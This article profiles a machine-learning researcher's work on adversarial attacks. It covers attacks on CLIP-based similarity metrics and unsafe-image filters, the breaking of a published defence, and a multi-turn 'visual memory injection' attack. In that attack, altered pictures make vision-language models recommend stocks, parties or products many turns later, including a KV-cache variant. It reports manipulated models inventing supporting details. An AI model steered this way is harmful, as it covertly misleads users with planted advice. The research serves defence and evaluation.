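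Their main test used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. A metric is right when it makes the same choice, so guessing scores 50%. The attacker alters the reference image.

A second test used a filter for pornographic images. The filter compares each new image with 1,500 labelled ones (500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 in between) and gives it the label of the most similar one. The attacker, who knows the encoder but not the labelled images, alters unsafe images to make them pass as safe. The table shows the percentage of cases each metric got right. The encoders in the three CLIP rows are all ConvNeXts.

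| Metric | Human choices, unaltered | Human choices, ε = 4/255 | Unsafe images, unaltered | Unsafe images, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 95.6 | 5.4 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 65.8 | 26.2 |

DreamSim combines three encoders and trains them on human choices from NIGHTS. LipSim is an earlier attempt at a robust metric.

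Adversarial training usually lowers performance on unaltered images, as it did in LLaVA, but here it brought CLIP closer to human judgement even on those images. Croce and colleagues found this for every CLIP encoder they tried, but DINO, an image encoder trained without text, gained only 0.7 points on NIGHTS. They suspect that adversarial training suppresses details people cannot see and leaves the encoder relying on features that carry meaning, but did not test this directly. The robustness is also uneven. On BAPPS, a dataset of small distorted image patches, FARE scored 19.0% under attack and TeCoA 26.8%, both worse than guessing.

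TeCoA agrees with people better than FARE does but is worse at catching unsafe images. Croce and colleagues think this is because FARE preserves more of what CLIP originally learned, which fits the results of the 2024 paper. Similarly, training FARE on human choices raised its score on unaltered NIGHTS images to 95.3% but lowered the share of unaltered unsafe images it caught to 85.0%.

LAION, which publishes large collections of images and captions for training AI, has used a detector built on ordinary CLIP to remove unsafe images from its data. Croce and colleagues found that it caught 99.6% of unsafe images when they were unaltered and 28.2% after an attack at 8/255. Rejecting any image flagged by either this detector or the FARE filter caught 91.0% of the attacked images, but the share of harmless images accepted fell from 98.2% to 89.6%. Someone assembling billions of images could probably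 accept that loss, but a website that blocks its users' uploads might not. Croce and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Re-testing a published defence

All these robustness figures depend on how strong the attack was, and in 2024 Schlarmann helped to show how inaccurate such a figure can be. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed a defence for image classifiers called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It feeds the classifier several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and combines predictions from several of the model's internal layers. They reported that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. Attacks on the defence also tended to add recognisable features of the target class, such as a cat's, to the image, which had previously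 been a sign of a robust model.

Two teams examined the defence separately and then merged their results. One was Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, and the other included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both known for breaking published defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) traced the overestimate to gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer point an attacker towards the altered images that would fool it, although such images still exist. The random noise and the rule for combining predictions caused the masking. As a check, the researchers changed the model so that every picture was certain to have a successful attack nearby, but the original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases.

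In their own attacks, they averaged the gradients over many random runs, used a simplified copy of the model that takes a plain average of the predictions, and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. At a radius of 8/255, this cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The starting figures come from models they trained with the released code, which is why the first is below 72%. They tested only 100 images, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

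In the first version, written before Schlarmann's team joined, the attack also had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted radius. Fort found the bug, and the joint version corrects it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

They also warn that recognisable patterns in an attack do not prove a model robust. The perceptual metrics paper presents similar patterns as an advantage of robust encoders, but its robustness figures do not depend on them. Croce and colleagues also ran longer attacks and an attack that needs no gradients, and neither lowered the scores significantly.

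### Work outside robustness

Schlarmann was first author of *FuseLIP*, a paper on embedding an image and a text together. CLIP gives each its own embedding, which is awkward for someone who wants to search with, say, a photograph of a jacket and the words "in red". Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) turned images into tokens, like the pieces of words that a language model reads, and trained a single encoder on image and text tokens together, so that the two can influence each other at every layer. They report that this worked better on several tasks than methods that encode image and text separately and merge the results afterwards.

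He was also the second of five authors, with Morshuis as first author, on "Mind the Detail", a paper on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) at the 2025 medical imaging conference MICCAI. An accelerated scan records less data than a normal one, so more than one image can fit the same measurements. The paper proposes generating reconstructions that differ in what they show, to uncover details that matter for a diagnosis.

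### Red teaming and PaperBench

Schlarmann says he did paid red-teaming projects for OpenAI, testing the safety and reliability of new models and features. Red teaming means attacking a system on its maker's behalf to find faults before others do. The dates and description of this work come from Schlarmann himself, who does not name the models or say what he found.

OpenAI does thank Schlarmann by name for helping to validate the grading criteria in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning research. The test uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, including Robust CLIP. Two OpenAI engineers drafted the criteria for each paper, and one of the paper's authors then checked them and cleared up ambiguities. This help mattered because papers leave a lot out. According to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), the text of the 20 papers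 fully specifies only 45.4% of what the criteria require.

An agent receives the paper and the author's clarifications and has to write all the code without looking at the original. The graders run its program on a fresh machine, and a language model then marks each requirement as passed or failed. Of the 106 requirements for Robust CLIP, 70 cover whether the code is right, eight whether it ran and 28 whether the results match the paper's. The requirements form a tree with a weight on every branch, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a paper had two branches with weights 2 and 1, and an agent scored 50% on the first and 0% on the second, its total score would be (2 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 3, or about 33%.

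In the 2025 tests, the best agent on Robust CLIP used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It averaged 29.6% over three runs, compared with 21.0% across all 20 papers. In the same setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20.1% and its o1 scored 13.3%. These scores mostly reflect code that looked right. Across all the papers, Claude scored 35.4% on code requirements but only 0.7% on matching results. People with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each.

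Newer models have since scored higher. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a document on the model's safety and capabilities, that it had outscored all earlier OpenAI models on ten of the papers. The ten probably do not include Robust CLIP, because OpenAI kept only papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and ImageNet is much larger. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but does not specify whether it is for the full test or an easier version that grades only the code. Either way, the score is well above the 2025 results, when o1 scored 43.4% on the easier version and no model passed 26% on the full one. Later scores are harder to interpret, because newer models may have seen the papers' published code in training, a risk that Starace and colleagues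 pointed out.

*NatureBench* (2026) describes similar tests that researchers have since built for other sciences, including materials science and particle physics. In October 2026, UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The best agent scored above 90%, which counted as full reproduction, on 14% of the tasks.

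## Attacks in long conversations, public statements and present position, 2026

The targeted attack of 2023 relied on the user typing a particular prompt straight after uploading the picture. In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein presented an attack without this weakness in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. In their scenario, an attacker alters an attractive picture and posts it online. A user finds it and asks a vision-language model where it was taken. The model answers correctly and then helps with other tasks, such as organising an email inbox. Many questions later, the user asks which stock to buy, and the altered picture causes the model to recommend GameStop.

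### How the attack works

A vision-language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, known as the context. A picture uploaded at the start normally stays in the context until the conversation ends, so it can influence every later reply, even on unrelated subjects. The attacker can't foresee what the user will discuss before asking the question the attack targets, but the picture will still be in the context at that point.

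The attacker chooses an opening question $t_a$ with its correct answer $y_a$, and a trigger question $t_\star$ with the planted message $y_\star$. The attack then looks for an altered picture $\tilde x$, within the radius ε of the original $x$, that solves

$$\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\log p\big(y_a\mid t_a,\tilde x\big)+\log p\big(y_\star\mid c^{(k)},\,t_\star,\,\tilde x\big),$$

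where $c^{(k)}$ is a sample conversation that comes before the trigger question and $k$ sets its length.

The first term rewards a correct answer to the opening question. Schlarmann and Hein call this benign anchoring, and without it the model tends to output the planted message in reply to other questions too. The second term rewards the planted message after the trigger question. The attack varies $k$ as it runs, which they call context-cycling, so that the picture works in conversations of different lengths.

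The objective includes only the opening answer and the planted message. It does not directly reward normal replies to the questions in between, so experiments were needed to show whether those replies stay normal.

### Tests on three models

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three models with between 8 and 9 billion parameters each, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are two generations of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is a newer relative of the LLaVA model in the 2024 paper.

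The pictures were 20 everyday photographs from COCO and 20 of striking but lesser-known landmarks that people might ask a model to identify, such as Belogradchik Fortress in Bulgaria. For the landmarks, the planted message told the user to buy GameStop stock or vote for the "National Freedom Party". The message for the COCO photographs recommended a Motorola Moto G56 phone or a nonexistent "Apple iCar". The perturbation radius was 8/255.

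A test conversation had up to 27 turns, each a question and a reply. It began with the opening question and ended with the trigger question, with up to 25 others in between. The sample conversations used to make the pictures had at most eight turns. The questions in between came from three lists. The first two were equally varied in topic, and the third was all about planning a holiday. The attack had already used six questions from the first list but none from the other two.

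An attack counts as a success only if the model gives the planted message at the right moment and keeps quiet about it before. For $N$ pictures, the combined success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR}_\wedge=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s^{\text{target}}_i\cdot s^{\text{context}}_i .$$

Here $s^{\text{target}}_i$ is 1 if the last reply contains the required keywords, such as "GameStop", and nothing from a list of competitors and refusals, and 0 otherwise. The other factor, $s^{\text{context}}_i$, is 1 if no earlier reply contains a keyword from the planted message, and 0 otherwise. In a hypothetical example, if the planted message appears at the end of 16 out of 20 conversations, but the model had already mentioned GameStop in four of those 16, the rate is 12/20, or 60%.

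Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates as curves and give no exact figures. For every combination of model and planted message, at least some pictures worked, and the attack could still succeed with more than 10,000 tokens between the picture and the trigger question. It also worked with the two unused lists of questions. Rewording the opening and trigger questions lowered the success rate slightly.

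Qwen3-VL was generally more robust than Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was the most vulnerable in most cases. The reason is unclear, because the two Qwen models differ in both image encoder and language model. But LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is built on the same language model as Qwen3-VL, so the language model alone probably does not explain Qwen3-VL's advantage.

The models often made up reasons for the planted advice. Qwen2.5-VL praised the safety features of the non-existent car and listed mostly wrong technical details for a phone released after the model. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 told one user that it had bought some GameStop shares for itself that day. Such additions could make the advice more convincing, but the claim about buying shares could reveal that the advice was planted.

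Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions of the method on Qwen3-VL with the GameStop message to see what each part contributed. An adaptation of the 2023 attack failed almost completely after the first turn, partly because the message leaked into unrelated replies. Benign anchoring reduced the leaks but helped only in very short conversations. Adding a sample conversation of fixed length helped considerably, and varying the length worked best, especially after several turns. Leaks usually occurred early in the conversation.

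They also tested the pictures made for Qwen3-VL on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The GameStop message appeared about as often as it did with Qwen3-VL. A company that adapts a public model and keeps its own version secret may therefore still expose its users, because an attacker can make the pictures using only the public model.

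### How far the results reach

In the abstract, Schlarmann and Hein conclude that "large-scale manipulation of users is feasible". An average success rate is a poor guide to that risk, because an attacker can test many pictures in advance and post only those that work. One such picture could reach many people, but it would affect only those who give it to a vulnerable model. The attack also requires white-box access to that model or to the one it was fine-tuned from. Schlarmann and Hein call attacks on models available only through a company's interface an open challenge. They did not measure whether people would follow the planted advice, so the experiments show that an attacker can manipulate the models' answers, but not that this would manipulate users.

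The scenario also depends on the picture still working as an attack after it is shared online. Many websites compress or resize uploads, and the experiments do not cover this. Each conversation contained a single picture, whereas real users may upload several.

Schlarmann and Hein describe the changes as imperceptible, although the 2024 paper said that an attentive user might notice changes half as large. Some of the replies could also reveal the attack. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL began its advice on email with "You cannot organize your email inbox using this picture". In another, it mentioned the landmark from the picture in its holiday tips. The keyword test misses such oddities because neither reply mentions GameStop.

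Four people judged 56 replies to check the keyword test. They agreed with it in every case on whether the planted message was present, and rated the replies in between as helpful in 95.2% of their judgements. All 56 replies came from conversations that the test had counted as successes, so the check shows that the successes were real, but not how many near misses the test left out. Qwen3-VL once recommended an Apple iMac to someone looking for a car, and then explained that it was a computer. The keyword test counts this as a failed attack, although the picture had clearly affected the answer.

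### Defences and later work

Schlarmann and Hein did not test any defence, including FARE, the robust image encoder from the 2024 paper. None of the three models uses the CLIP encoder that FARE replaces, so testing this defence would require training a robust version of each model's own encoder. It is unclear whether such encoders would stop the attack, especially at 8/255, where targeted attacks on FARE had largely succeeded in tests by Malik and colleagues.

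One possible defence is to remove the picture from the context once the conversation has moved on. In October 2026, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL, with the same pictures and planted messages, in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*. The original attack never succeeded when the model could no longer access the picture at the trigger question. With this defence, however, the user can no longer ask about the picture.

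However, an attacker can prepare for this defence. A model saves intermediate results for each token of a conversation in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. Results saved while the picture was visible can retain information about it. Dobre and colleagues changed the objective to reward the planted message after the picture's removal. Their pictures then succeeded in roughly 80 to 90% of conversations for the stock and party messages, and 40 to 60% for the car and phone messages. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, the stock and party messages still appeared in 73% of conversations after six unrelated turns.

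Their attack can still work when a system replaces the conversation with the model's own summary, provided the system keeps the saved results for the summary. The planted message appeared in 89% of conversations when the picture stayed visible until the model finished the summary, and in 70% when it was visible only in the first turn. Conversations in which the summary or an earlier reply mentioned the target counted as failures. These are best-case figures, because Dobre and colleagues kept the most successful of three versions of the picture for each case.

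The message never appeared when they recomputed the cache for the same text with the unaltered picture. Developers could therefore block this route of attack by discarding the cache along with the picture and reprocessing the remaining text, but this takes time and memory and can make the model less accurate.

Dobre and colleagues also had a language model grade the replies in between, because they considered keyword matching imprecise. Their basic attack, like the original, rewarded only the opening answer and the planted message. In one test with the phone message, the replies in between averaged 0.46 out of 1 for quality under this attack. A version that also rewarded normal replies in between, among other changes, raised the average to 0.92. The task was harder than in the original attack, so the 0.46 does not directly apply to that attack, but it suggests that benign anchoring alone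 may not keep a conversation normal.

Schlarmann and Hein posted the February paper as a preprint on 17 February 2026. Dobre and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in October, and it does not seem to have appeared at a conference.

### Public statements on AI safety

Schlarmann has made few public statements on AI safety, most of them jointly in papers. In 2023, he and Hein called for countermeasures in every deployed model of the type they had attacked. In 2026, they called for better robustness against their new attack and asked developers to extend safety tests of assistants that process images to long conversations as well as single replies. They wanted these tests to check both what a model refuses to do and whether someone can covertly steer it towards a particular answer after a long stretch of normal conversation.

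Their experiments support this recommendation. The altered pictures are designed to leave the first answer correct, so a test that checked only that answer could easily miss the attack. Schlarmann and Hein say they described the threat to support safer deployment. They also released their code, which lets developers test their own models but could also help attackers.

Two statements come from Schlarmann alone. In his university profile, he calls robustness and reliability "vital" if machine learning is to succeed in practice. When he shared the 2026 paper on Hugging Face, a website for AI models and research, he added a one-sentence summary of the attack. Apart from the 2024 ICML talk, he appears to have no public talks or interviews, and no public statements on AI governance or catastrophic risks from AI.

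### Present position

In April 2026, Schlarmann described himself as a doctoral candidate at the Tübingen AI Center and IMPRS-IS, supervised by Hein. He has supervised bachelor's students at the university and taught tutorials for two master's courses, one on statistical machine learning and one on the mathematics behind it. He also listed himself as a 2026 reviewer for the machine learning conferences ICML and AISTATS.

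In August 2026, the University of Tübingen's page on Hein's group did not list Schlarmann among its former researchers. By early December, there was no public sign that he had defended his thesis or taken a new post.
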